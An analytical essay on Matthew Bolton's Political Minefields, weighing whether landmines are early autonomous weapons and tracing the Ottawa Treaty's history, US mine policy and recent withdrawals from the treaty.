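# Matthew Bolton's Political Minefields: landmines as automated killing and as a precedent for regulating autonomous weapons

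## What does Political Minefields say about landmines and automated killing?

Matthew Breay Bolton's *Political Minefields: The Struggle against Automated Killing* (2020) is a history of weapons that kill without a person deciding on each victim. Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University, begins with landmines and cluster bombs, whose unexploded remnants still kill people in countries long at peace. He ends with what campaigners call "killer robots", weapons that would find and attack people by themselves.

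Bolton came to the subject as an aid worker, living among minefields in Bosnia and northern Iraq in the early 2000s. In *Withdrawing from Mine Ban Treaty Would Be a Self-Inflicted Strategic Defeat* (2025), he recalled the "cold dread of overgrown fields and abandoned houses" he had developed there. He took a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2009 and joined Pace University in 2011. His early research dealt with the political economy of mine clearance, according to the university's profile, *Matthew Bolton*. He also campaigns in the disarmament movements he writes about. He worked with the anti-nuclear coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, and he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on military robots.

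A landmine is an explosive charge that its victim triggers. A soldier hides the mine, arms it and leaves. After that, anyone who steps on the pressure plate or catches the tripwire sets it off, whether an enemy infantryman the same night or a herder thirty years later. Specialists call such a mine victim-activated, unlike a command-detonated mine, which an operator fires while watching the target. An anti-personnel mine is set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and an anti-vehicle mine by a vehicle, usually a tank.

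Most governments have given up anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring them. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Much of the pressure for it came from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. Diplomats had first tried to address mines through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Since 2014 governments have used the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" over these weapons, which means that people know enough about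 each use of force and have enough power over it.

### A travelogue of minefields

In an interview about *Political Minefields* for Pace's website, Bolton described the book as "a political history of explosive traps", told as a kind of travelogue. It opens in Bosnia with the controlled explosion of a mine during a clearance operation. After the introduction, the book goes country by country, and each chapter title pairs a place with a type of war: Laos ("Automated Air War"), Cambodia ("Proxy War"), Bosnia ("New War"), Afghanistan ("War on Terror"), then Sudan and South Sudan ("Everywhere War"). The seventh and last chapter, "Killer Robots: Digital War, USA", covers autonomous weapons, and an epilogue, "Survivorhood", takes place at the United Nations. Most of the book's 248 pages are about unexploded bombs rather than artificial intelligence.

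Bolton's sources are survivors, deminers, soldiers, mercenaries, aid workers and diplomats. According to the publisher's description, the title *Political Minefields* also refers to the political quarrels and interests behind every minefield, which put the mines there and keep anyone from clearing them.

Bolton uses "explosive traps" to cover landmines, booby traps, unexploded ordnance, improvised bombs, automated bombing systems and killer robots. In his account, they all put distance, in space or in time, between the person who uses the weapon and the person it kills. They have little engineering in common. Some are traps by design, such as landmines, while others become traps by accident, such as a cluster bomblet left in a Lao rice field because its fuse failed when it was dropped.

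*Political Minefields* has had little independent scrutiny. Academic journals seem not to have reviewed it, and the praise that booksellers reprint comes largely from people close to the author or the cause. The endorsers include Jody Williams, who wrote the foreword, Rae McGrath, a co-founder of the ICBL, and David Keen, a professor at the university where Bolton took his doctorate. Their remarks still indicate what kind of book it is. Keen values it for showing how local politics and money undermine well-meant mine clearance, and McGrath calls the turn to killer robots a "segue".

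Jeff Abramson reviewed the book in three paragraphs in *November 2020 Books of Note*, a column in the magazine Arms Control Today. He found that Bolton, while open about being part of the disarmament movement, "maintains a critical distance" and often points to the dilemmas of frightened belligerents. He also highlighted Bolton's admission that his presence as a white Western man in these places "has not been unambiguously helpful". The review is friendly, as Arms Control Today is a sympathetic venue, but it isn't the publisher's own promotion.

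### Why armies automate, and what follows

In a 2020 essay for ICRAC, Bolton describes the book as a history of "efforts to avoid responsibility for violence" through remote and automated weapons. He quotes William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, as wanting to "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Replacing soldiers with machines keeps those soldiers out of danger. It also makes it harder to identify anyone who decided on a particular death, which Bolton calls cowardice in the Pace interview.

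Bolton's main historical case is the American air war in Laos, the setting of the book's first country chapter. By 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was looking for an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. John Correll's *Igloo White*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in August a panel of 47 scientific advisers, the Jasons, told him the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. They proposed a two-part barrier. One part, against people on foot, would cross Vietnam just below the demilitarised zone between North and South. The other, against vehicles, would consist of mines and battery-powered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's supply route through Laos. McNamara put the cost of the system at about $1 billion.

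The motives here were more mixed than Bolton's phrase suggests. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send in large numbers of ground troops to stop the trucks. It used machines instead. The secrecy fits his reading better. The office in charge had a deliberately bland cover name, Defense Communications Planning Group, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

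The system, code-named Igloo White, started work in late 1967. Aircraft dropped sensors along the trail that detected sound or ground vibrations. A plane circling overhead relayed their signals to a surveillance centre, where a unit called Task Force Alpha handled the data. Target coordinates then went to attack aircraft. The Americans eventually dropped 20,000 sensors. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration, a US government programme, the anti-vehicle sector in central Laos measured 100 by 40 kilometres, and the anti-personnel sector to its south-east measured 100 by 20. "We wired the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine," an Air Force analyst said in 1971. Machines had taken over the watching, but people still worked in the surveillance centre and the cockpits.

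Bolton next argues that people do not behave as the designers of such systems assume. In the ICRAC essay, he writes that communist soldiers sent animals down the trail, hung bags of urine near the "people sniffers" (detectors of human scent) and played tapes of vehicle noise beside the microphones, so that American aircraft bombed places where there were no guerrillas. Responsible Statecraft (2022), an online magazine critical of US military policy, gives much the same account, but with buckets instead of bags. Some caution is warranted, because stories like these tend to become exaggerated as people retell them. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website with veterans' recollections, includes other stories of soldiers moving the sensors or driving trucks in circles around them, and marks them as unverified.

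The sensor system failed regardless of the urine. Responsible Statecraft estimates that it cost about a billion dollars a year for five years, almost $40 billion in today's money, and blames the failure on the delay between a sensor tripping and a bomb landing. The trucks had moved by the time the aircraft came. At times Task Force Alpha responded by carpet-bombing a whole area where a single sensor might have gone off, which gave up the precision the sensors were meant to provide. The air-dropped mines had already proved fairly ineffective by mid-1968, and the sensors became the main part of the programme.

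Bolton's older example is El Alamein, in Egypt, where the German and Italian armies laid enormous minefields before the battle of late 1942. In his one-sentence account, Allied troops simply marched through, "taking the casualties", and used the mines they found for their own purposes. This supports him only in part. The minefields did not save the armies behind them, but they did cause the casualties he mentions in passing, which was their purpose.

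Bolton's evidence is strongest on what happens to civilians after the soldiers leave. He reports hearing the same story of devices left behind in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia, Iraq, Laos and South Sudan. Afghan children lose limbs to mines armed decades ago, and Lao farmers risk setting off bomblets when they plough. In his 2025 article, he adds that mines from the Second World War still kill civilians in North Africa. He also describes Russian anti-personnel mines in Afghanistan that erosion had exposed just behind a flimsy roadside fence. Mines, at least, can cause this harm without malfunctioning, since a mine that kills a herder in peacetime is working as designed.

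The devices can also harm the armies that use them. Abramson takes this point from the book when he writes that weapons of remote warfare "are also traps for those who use them". Bolton gave an example on a 2025 podcast, New Frontiers' *Nukes, Landmines, and Disarmament*. Insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq made improvised bombs with explosive from abandoned and unexploded munitions, and these bombs became one of the main causes of American casualties.

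After this bleak history, Bolton ends with a more hopeful argument, that organised citizens can change the rules. His example is Tun Channareth, a Cambodian landmine survivor known as Reth, whom he met in a sculpture garden in Siem Reap. Reth had protested outside the UN building when the major powers refused to work towards a ban, and at the Geneva negotiations in 1996 he had urged diplomats to remove the "landmines of their hearts". When the ICBL won the Nobel Prize, he received the medal on its behalf. Bolton told his Pace interviewer that he had been struggling to find a voice for the book, and that he found it on the motorcycle taxi ride back to his guesthouse, when he decided to introduce readers to people like Reth.

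International relations, Bolton's discipline, tends to explain weapons by rivalry between states. He thinks it misses how much activists influence what politicians, diplomats and even soldiers think a weapon is for. Bolton, Njeri and Benjamin-Britton's *Humanitarian Disarmament Movement* credits a loose coalition of small and medium-sized states, aid agencies and advocacy groups with the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Bolton told New Frontiers that the first draft of the mine ban contained nothing on help for victims, and that survivors in the coalition were scandalised and insisted on including it.

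### Whether automated barriers work

In the ICRAC essay, Bolton writes that algorithmic warfare "never delivers on its promise of victory by remote control". Read strictly, this is a claim about winning wars, and it is fairly safe because no army has won a war with mines alone.

Bolton also argues that minefields do little to stop an invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all neighbours of Russia, gave formal notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Treaty (Arms Control Today, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Bolton told New Frontiers that a barrier minefield would probably delay a Russian advance by only "a few hours, if that". In his article on the withdrawals, he points out that Soviet minefields in Afghanistan failed to stop the mujahideen and that Iraqi ones barely slowed the American invasion of 2003. He adds that Russia has shown in Chechnya and Ukraine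 that it will accept appalling losses.

Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023 is hard to reconcile with this. It was meant to break through to the south and cut Russia's land route to Crimea. Frank Sauer's *An Ethical Mine Field* (2024) describes the vast Russian minefields that the offensive met in the Zaporizhzhia and Donetsk regions, in places with several anti-tank mines stacked on top of one another. Sauer judges that anti-tank mines played a crucial role in impeding the offensive and eventually in thwarting it. He is a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich and has himself argued against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

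Bolton's precedents differ significantly from Ukraine's situation in 2023, when it had to send vehicles through deep minefields, under fire, without control of the air. The mujahideen were guerrillas who could choose when and where to move, and they did not need to push columns of armour across a defended line. The Americans in 2003 controlled the air and faced a much weaker army.

In using the word "delay", Bolton also concedes more than he seems to intend, because delaying the enemy is most of what a minefield is for. The Marine Corps Association's *Drone-Delivered Minefields* argues for new mines because they would hold up enemy armour long enough for other weapons to hit it. Even a few hours' delay can leave armour dangerously exposed to artillery. Attacking armies take the problem seriously too. In *Successful Large-Scale Combat Operations Require Artificially Intelligent Breaching Munitions*,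 Michael Carvelli (2026) argues that the US Army needs a new class of munition for breaching obstacles to succeed in a large war.

Comparing Ukraine with Laos suggests why one automated barrier held and the other failed. In Laos, Igloo White's sensors lay on the trail but its bombs were on aircraft elsewhere, so trucks escaped between detection and bombing. A mine has its sensor and charge in one case, so there is no such delay. Attackers can also get through a minefield by finding or clearing lanes, but that takes time, during which the defender can shoot at them.

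The 2023 minefields are not an argument for leaving the Ottawa Treaty, because the mines that Sauer credits are anti-tank mines, which every member may lay. Bolton adds that mines are most useful in ambushes, where command-detonated ones can be aimed better and are also legal. By leaving, the five governments therefore gained the use of anti-personnel mines, which armies have traditionally scattered among anti-tank mines to slow soldiers trying to remove them. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, considers it highly unlikely that this brings a significant military advantage. A writer for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) answers that the moral danger of using mines under controls is smaller than the danger of losing a war.

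Bolton is right about victory but wrong, or at least much too sweeping, about mines as obstacles. The harm to Afghan children and Lao farmers is a better argument against anti-personnel mines than the claim that they are useless, because it doesn't depend on whether the barrier held. A single well-defended minefield can disprove the claim of uselessness.

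## Is a landmine an early form of autonomous weapon?

*Political Minefields* moves from landmines to killer robots, which makes sense only if the two have something important in common. Bolton, Nash and Moyes had argued that they do in *Ban autonomous armed robots*, published in 2012, eight years before the book. They wrote that each weapon attacks automatically once it senses something, such as a footstep on a mine or an outline that a robot's infrared sensor picks up, and called this "killing by machine", though they conceded that the relationship "may seem stretched".

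The argument for calling a landmine an early autonomous weapon is that both can kill without anyone deciding to kill the particular victim. The people who design and lay a mine fix in advance what will set it off, such as a certain weight on a plate. When something meets that condition, the mine explodes without anyone firing it. An autonomous weapon works in the same way, with better sensors and a longer list of conditions. If a mine is objectionable because nobody decides to kill the particular victim, an autonomous weapon is objectionable for the same reason.

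In her foreword to the book, which Bolton quotes in his ICRAC essay, Jody Williams argues that the developers of armed robots are designing "mines that actively seek out their targets" and that can fly and follow a person.

### Who decides on the victim

One objection to the claim that nobody decides on a mine's victim is that the soldier who laid the mine did. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue similarly about robots, saying that humans are always part of the decision to kill because they build and program the machines. The international lawyer O'Connell answers in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that this ignores the time between programming and killing. If someone programs a computer to kill months or years before an operation, she argues, no meaningful human involvement remains when it does so. She traces weapons that the target triggers back to camouflaged pits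 and spring guns. She wants a treaty requiring a person to make the decision to kill at, or very near, the time of the lethal impact.

O'Connell's argument is the stronger one, with one qualification. Gunners shelling a wood rarely know whom they will hit, so not knowing the individual victim doesn't distinguish mines from ordinary weapons. But gunners do choose when and where to strike, using what they know that day. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war and has no connection with Bolton's ICRAC, describes the difference more carefully. It wrote that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise timing or location of the strike (ICRC, 2021). A minelayer knows the location to within a metre, but not who will set off the mine or in which decade.

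Even so, the lack of a human decision to fire may not be what makes a mine objectionable. A command-detonated mine can contain the same explosive and do the same damage, but it is legal under the Ottawa Treaty because an operator fires it. The treaty also does not ban anti-vehicle mines, even though victims trigger them. Governments evidently did not think an automatic trigger was enough to condemn a weapon, and they banned only mines that combine one with a human target.

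Bolton and colleagues want to prohibit fully autonomous targeting in everything from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex systems under development. They concede only that missile defence might need separate consideration. Their position is consistent, but it means the 1997 ban covers only part of what they object to.

Their worry about anti-vehicle mines was also practical. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), a paper by a British group that scrutinises new weapons, appeared as diplomats in the CCW returned to the subject. Its starting point is that a victim-activated weapon can spare civilians only if its trigger ignores them or somebody keeps them away. Weight, the usual trigger, is "a very poor proxy for military status". Fences and warning signs are no more reliable, because they deteriorate in wartime and people under pressure walk past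 them. Governments in the CCW had nevertheless tended to accept some risk to civilians and weigh it against military need.

Article 36 argued that the same reasoning would also permit armed machines that roam about and hit military and civilian vehicles at random, as long as somebody had judged the whole deployment "proportionate". No army would describe its plans that way, but the argument is hard to fault. Once governments agree that no person need approve each explosion of a mine, they need some further principle to require approval for each shot by a robot.

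### How the Red Cross and the Pentagon classify mines

Like Bolton, the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, strikes when its sensors detect heat, movement, shape, weight or some other signal that fits a general "target profile". The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. The ICRC therefore considers victim-activated mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons", but not command-detonated ones.

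The ICRC's survey of military practice complicates the comparison, however. According to the survey, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They mostly keep civilians out of the area, and an operator can nearly always step in. Armies have used mines with far less restraint. Mines are the crudest autonomous weapons and have the worst record, partly because of how armies have chosen to use them.

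The American position is less clear. The Pentagon's 2012 definition was similar, but O'Connell points out that its words "select and engage" exclude many weapons that work by themselves. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, explicitly excludes mines from its scope.

This exemption is not an official finding that mines lack autonomy, because the same list exempts autonomous cyber capabilities. It is convenient, though, because an ordinary pressure-plate mine lacks two safeguards that the directive requires. Autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching them off.

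The American rules are unsettled. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a hurried revision might limit commanders' judgement over the use of force. In July Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapon" meant.

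### Sauer's objection and the PARM

Frank Sauer, a Munich researcher, rejects the ICRC's classification. He argues that a tripwire mine is either off or on. It doesn't select targets, so it cannot discriminate between a soldier and a civilian, and it has no autonomy in the relevant sense. Some anti-tank mines do select their targets, if crudely, and they are legal. If Sauer is right, the continuity argument is wrong about the history, because governments banned mines that had no autonomy while continuing to allow some that did.

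His example is the PARM, a German anti-tank mine built on 1980s technology. It stands on a tripod in cover beside the road, rather than under it like most mines, and is connected to a thin fibre-optic cable that vehicles drive over. A sensor measures the light in the cable. A car presses too lightly to set off the mine, but a tank triggers it by squeezing the cable enough or destroying it with its tracks. The PARM then fires an armour-piercing warhead into the tank's side. It deactivates itself after a period, but nobody can switch it off remotely.

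The PARM is a poor basis for such a sharp distinction. Its cable responds to a squeeze above a certain strength, just as a tripwire responds to a pull above a certain strength, and Sauer himself later calls it a "tripwire-style cable". The two triggers differ in how well they match lawful targets. Pressure separates tanks from cars fairly well, but the strength of a pull on a wire can't separate soldiers from civilians. This matters a great deal in law, which requires attackers to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Still, both mines rely on a device to sort targets, and no person checks the result.

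Sauer's argument is stronger when he imagines a successor to the PARM that uses AI. This mine would keep the cable and add a thermal camera and an acoustic sensor, and machine-learning software would compare their readings with the profile of a Russian T-72 tank. It would fire only at something that weighed as much as a tank and looked, sounded and gave off heat like a T-72. Soldiers could turn it on and off remotely over an encrypted network. He adds that some mines now coming onto the market work in much the same way.

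He concludes that more autonomy can mean fewer wrongful strikes, and his argument is even stronger than he makes it. If the new mine fires only when the cable and all the other sensors detect a target, any vehicle that sets it off would also have set off the old one. Sauer worries that a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre could trigger today's PARM. To trigger the successor, that lorry would also have to look and sound like a tank. The extra conditions can't add wrongful firings as long as the army lays the two mines in the same places for the same length of time.

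This guarantee depends on the cable. If a manufacturer omits the cable and relies on the camera alone, the new mine might fire at vehicles that would not have set off the old one. Sauer himself raises this danger, giving the example of an enemy who tricks the software into attacking a minivan.

### What a low error rate means at scale

Machine-learning software works with probabilities, so somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Sauer asks whether one false positive in a million would be safe enough, or whether the standard should be one in ten million. These figures are possible certification standards, not measured error rates for any real mine.

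Some assumed traffic gives these standards a scale. Suppose an army lays 10,000 of the new mines and each one senses 1,000 civilian vehicles a day. Both numbers are assumptions, and the second describes a busy road more than a front line. Suppose also that the error rate applies to each vehicle sensed. The expected number of wrongful firings is then the number of mines, times the vehicles per mine, times the error rate:

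- At one in a million: 10,000 × 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 a day.
- At one in ten million: 10,000 × 1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 a day.

Over a month, the mines would wrongly fire on about 300 civilian vehicles at the looser standard and 30 at the stricter one, if the army replaces the mines that go off. If the army closes the roads and traffic falls to 10 vehicles per mine a day, even the looser standard results in only one wrongful firing every ten days. In this example, closing the roads leaves far fewer wrongful firings than making the software ten times better.

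The danger is that armies will see good software as a reason to leave the roads open. The ICRC anticipates this and holds that technical features such as better sensors or self-deactivation do not by themselves satisfy the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. An average error rate can also hide clusters of errors. If the software misidentifies one model of farm vehicle, the same error is likely to occur in all 10,000 mines.

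### The objection that better sensors leave standing

Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, raises a different objection. In the ICRAC essay, Bolton quotes him as saying that people have "the right not to be killed by a machine". On this view, the crew of a correctly identified T-72 suffer the same wrong as the family in the minivan, because in both cases a device determined that they would be killed. Better sensors resolve the objection that mines kill indiscriminately, but not Asaro's.

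O'Connell gives a reason to take him seriously. She argues that even a soldier with a legal right to kill has to make a moral judgement, and that conscience and common sense seem impossible to program. Suppose the crew of a T-72 are trying to surrender as they drive past Sauer's imaginary mine. None of the sensors he lists would stop it from firing. Their deaths would not count as a false positive, because the software would have recognised the tank correctly. The ICRC (2026) makes a similar point about attacks on people, whose legal protection can change rapidly just before a strike.

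Sauer, who has made the same objection elsewhere, answers that armies already let anti-tank mines make life-and-death decisions. Existing practice is a weak reply to a moral claim, but it does show that anyone who holds to Asaro's right without exceptions has to give up anti-tank mines as well. Bolton, Nash and Moyes are willing to do that, though most governments are not.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects are too unpredictable, and restrict the rest. The special protection for people follows the law on mines. It is easier to defend as a way to prevent mistakes than as a principle against machines killing people, since attacking a tank can also kill the people inside. Mistakes are more likely with people because a man walking across a field may be a soldier, a deserter or a farmer, while a tank is always a military object.

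### Four weapons compared

The table compares the three mines with a mobile autonomous weapon, in this case a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever fits its target profile. The entries for the PARM and its successor are based on Sauer. The entries on responsibility are the least certain.

| | Tripwire mine | PARM | Imagined AI-enabled PARM | Mobile autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
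| Trigger | A pull on a wire | Pressure on a fibre-optic cable, or a break in it | Pressure, appearance, heat and sound that all fit a T-72 | Sensor readings that fit a target profile |
| Place | Where a soldier laid it | Beside a chosen route | Beside a chosen route | Anywhere in its search area |
| Duration | Possibly decades | Until it deactivates itself | Until soldiers switch it off | Usually until its fuel or battery runs out |
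| Ability to recall | None; someone has to clear it | None from a distance | Yes, while the network works | Depends on its design and its radio link |
| Who answers for a mistake | The commander who ordered it laid, if anyone can still identify them | The commander who ordered it laid | The unit controlling it, and perhaps whoever certified the software | Those who authorised and launched it, and perhaps whoever certified the software |

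Mines and robots differ most in how long they stay dangerous. Bolton's best evidence is of mines harming people decades after a war. A drone with an hour's battery life can't operate that long, although its warhead may fail to explode and remain dangerous as debris. Governments had recognised the problem of weapons outlasting their users' control by 1907, when, as the ICRC recounts, a convention required sea mines to be designed to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

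A mine's fixed location, however, makes it easier to guard against than a weapon that flies. Villagers can learn where a minefield is, and deminers can fence it, map it and eventually clear it, but nobody can fence off a flying weapon. A mine also senses only what passes it, whereas a drone searches for targets, so the drone may check far more vehicles or people in a day and make more mistakes at the same error rate. Williams's image of mines that follow people captures this difference accurately.

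The boundary between the two kinds of weapon is also less firm than the table suggests. The US Navy's CAPTOR, in a list that O'Connell quotes, is a sea mine that can fire a torpedo by itself. On land, engineer officer Andrew Trossen's Marine Corps Association essay on drone-delivered minefields proposes drone swarms that would lay anti-tank and anti-personnel charges, then arm, disarm, move or recover them within minutes. Trossen describes this as keeping a "human in the loop". The people in his plan would authorise activation, confirm coordinates and approve any reseeding or retrieval, but none would choose a particular victim.

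The Pentagon could plausibly classify a drone that lands, waits and explodes when a vehicle comes near as either an autonomous weapon or a mine. Its 2023 directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and three again before it enters service, but the directive does not apply to mines.

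## How was the landmine ban won, and how well has it held?

In the early 1990s nearly every army kept anti-personnel mines, and the law only restricted how armies could use them. By the end of 1997, 122 governments had signed a treaty banning them. The campaign for the treaty began with people who worked near minefields and saw the harm mines did after the fighting stopped.

### From Cambodia's amputees to the Ottawa signing

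Surgeons and deminers in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia collected much of the early evidence against landmines. In 1991 Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published the report *The Coward's War*, which estimated that one in every 236 people in Cambodia was an amputee. Such injuries were hard to justify, and campaigners could easily show them in photographs. Survivors such as Tun Channareth could also confront diplomats in person.

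Six organisations founded the ICBL in October 1992: Handicap International, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the two organisations behind the Cambodia report. The campaign therefore had lawyers, doctors, deminers and former soldiers from the start. It asked for a complete ban, with no exceptions for careful armies or better-made mines, which left governments little to negotiate.

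Some of the numbers in circulation were shaky. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that the Nobel Committee said there were probably more than a hundred million mines in the ground. Nobody had counted them, and the US State Department soon put the figure at 60 to 70 million, but the case for a ban didn't depend on which estimate was right.

Diplomats tried the CCW first. In May 1996 its members agreed on a stricter protocol, which still binds the United States. According to a Pentagon memorandum (Department of War, 2025), the protocol requires anti-personnel mines dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. Armies must also record their minefields and deal with them once the fighting ends. But soldiers could still lay long-lived mines by hand inside marked and guarded areas, and governments could put off some of the main rules for nine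 years. Because the CCW works by consensus, the states that used mines most could block anything stronger.

The weak result helped the campaign. Governments that wanted a ban had tried the official route and could now leave it without looking impatient.

They also had new military evidence from *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study by the retired British brigadier Patrick Blagden that the ICRC published the same spring. Blagden looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Minefields laid by the rules were slow and expensive to build, and they endangered the army that laid them. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the study's conclusion that the mines' harm far outweighed their limited military value.

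The ICRC already wanted a ban, and deciding a war is a demanding test for a weapon meant to cause delay. Still, the study changed the politics, because a minister who wanted to sign could now quote soldiers to answer the objections of his own general staff.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a conference in Ottawa. He closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. According to Global Rift, Canada's Library of Parliament attributes the success of this approach to a partnership with campaigners, a coalition of small and middle powers, and the decision to avoid UN forums that require consensus.

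Negotiators settled the text in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had already endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part, and a two-thirds majority was enough to adopt the treaty. The United States arrived late and demanded an exception for Korea, another for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and easier withdrawal for a state whose vital interests were at risk. Any one of these demands could have held up the treaty in the CCW, but in Oslo the United States lacked the votes, so it dropped its proposals and did not join the treaty.

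The ICBL won the Nobel Prize in October, and states signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December. It came into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Moving this quickly meant going ahead without the United States, Russia and China as members.

### What members must do

The 1996 protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. A government could have used the word "primarily" to keep a mine that killed people as a supposed side effect, and the negotiators in Oslo dropped it. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobby group FCNL, quotes the treaty's definition, which requires only that a mine be "designed" to explode in this way.

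The treaty exempts anti-vehicle mines, even those with an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tries to move the mine. This exemption let armies keep their tank barriers and made the treaty much easier to sign. It also left a gap, because a person can set off a sensitive anti-handling device without meaning to touch the mine.

Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and may not attach reservations. It has four years to destroy its stocks, apart from a small number kept for training, and ten years to clear its mined land. The stockpile deadline is fairly firm, but members can extend the clearance deadline, and many have. Croatia's first clearance deadline was in 2009, and it declared itself clear of mines in March 2026.

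Members that can afford it must also help with the care and rehabilitation of survivors. Survivors fought to include this obligation, but it is looser than the ban itself and sets no amount or deadline.

A member may leave by giving six months' notice. If it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban just when it began to constrain them. But the rule also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early, because it can't leave once the war has started.

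### Did the stigma reach states that never joined?

Bolton argues that the treaty not only secured its members' compliance but also stigmatised mines so strongly that states which refused to join still moved closer to the norm against them.

According to Landmine Monitor 2026, the ICBL's annual report, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Supporters cite this figure most often. It represents a large achievement, but it has little bearing on this question because these countries are members doing what they promised.

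American behaviour is better evidence, because the United States walked away from the treaty talks in Oslo but later came close to acting like a member. It used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Arms Control Today. It had made none since 1997, Just Security reported in 2014, when the Obama administration made that official policy. Obama's officials also promised to work towards joining the treaty, the Stimson Center recalls.

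Two things weaken the example. Congress had stopped American exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the signing, so the treaty can't have caused all of the restraint. The United States also spent those years fighting much weaker armies, so it had little need for defensive minefields. It still held just over three million anti-personnel mines in its active stockpile in 2014.

The decline in trade is harder to explain away. After the mid-1990s, governments almost stopped selling or giving each other anti-personnel mines, at least openly. A government can stop selling mines abroad without weakening its own defence, so even mild disapproval can be enough to end the trade. The United States had stopped too, but in 2024 the Biden administration promised anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

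Russia laid mines in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during the crisis of 2001–02. Global Rift therefore overstates the restraint of the major holdouts when it says that even they largely avoided using the weapon for years. The stigma seems to have worked best on states that could do without mines. It made using them more embarrassing, but a government that expected an invasion would still consider it.

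### American policy since December 2025

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the Biden-era restrictions on 2 December 2025. Under his interim policy, American forces may use anti-personnel mines anywhere in the world, and regional commanders can authorise them in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The memorandum praises mines for delaying an enemy and steering him into American fire "with reduced manpower requirements", which is the old argument for replacing soldiers with machines. Hegseth also ordered the forces to destroy only mines that no longer work or have become unsafe. A review was to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules apply until Hegseth signs a permanent policy.

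Some of the norm survives even in this policy, which forbids mines that stay active indefinitely. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it, a stricter rule than the 1996 protocol's. Hegseth's officials argue that such mines pose no long-term hazard. The Ottawa Treaty bans them anyway, because during those 30 days a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can. But if the timer works, it prevents the kind of injury that was the campaign's most powerful evidence, a farmer losing a leg decades later.

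Soon afterwards, in March 2026, four munitions experts identified American anti-tank mines in photographs taken near Shiraz in southern Iran, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This would be the first known American use of landmines in more than two decades. The mines came from Gator, an air-dropped system that can scatter both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) says that US forces "may have deployed" anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas, and asks for an explanation. The photographs illustrate how little a ban that exempts anti-vehicle mines protects a village, though they are not evidence that the United States has resumed using anti-personnel mines.

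### Why five members left

In December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first states to leave the treaty. Finland followed in January 2026, and Poland on 20 February. Lebanon joined in 2026, for a net fall from 166 member states to 162.

All five cited the worsening security situation. The ministers of Poland and the Baltic states also said in March 2025 that they wanted to give their forces more freedom of choice in defending NATO's eastern flank. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, looks for deeper causes in Finland's case. It points mainly to new judgements about how Russia fights, drawn from the war in Ukraine, but also to political shifts in Finland and the United States and to Finnish demography and finances.

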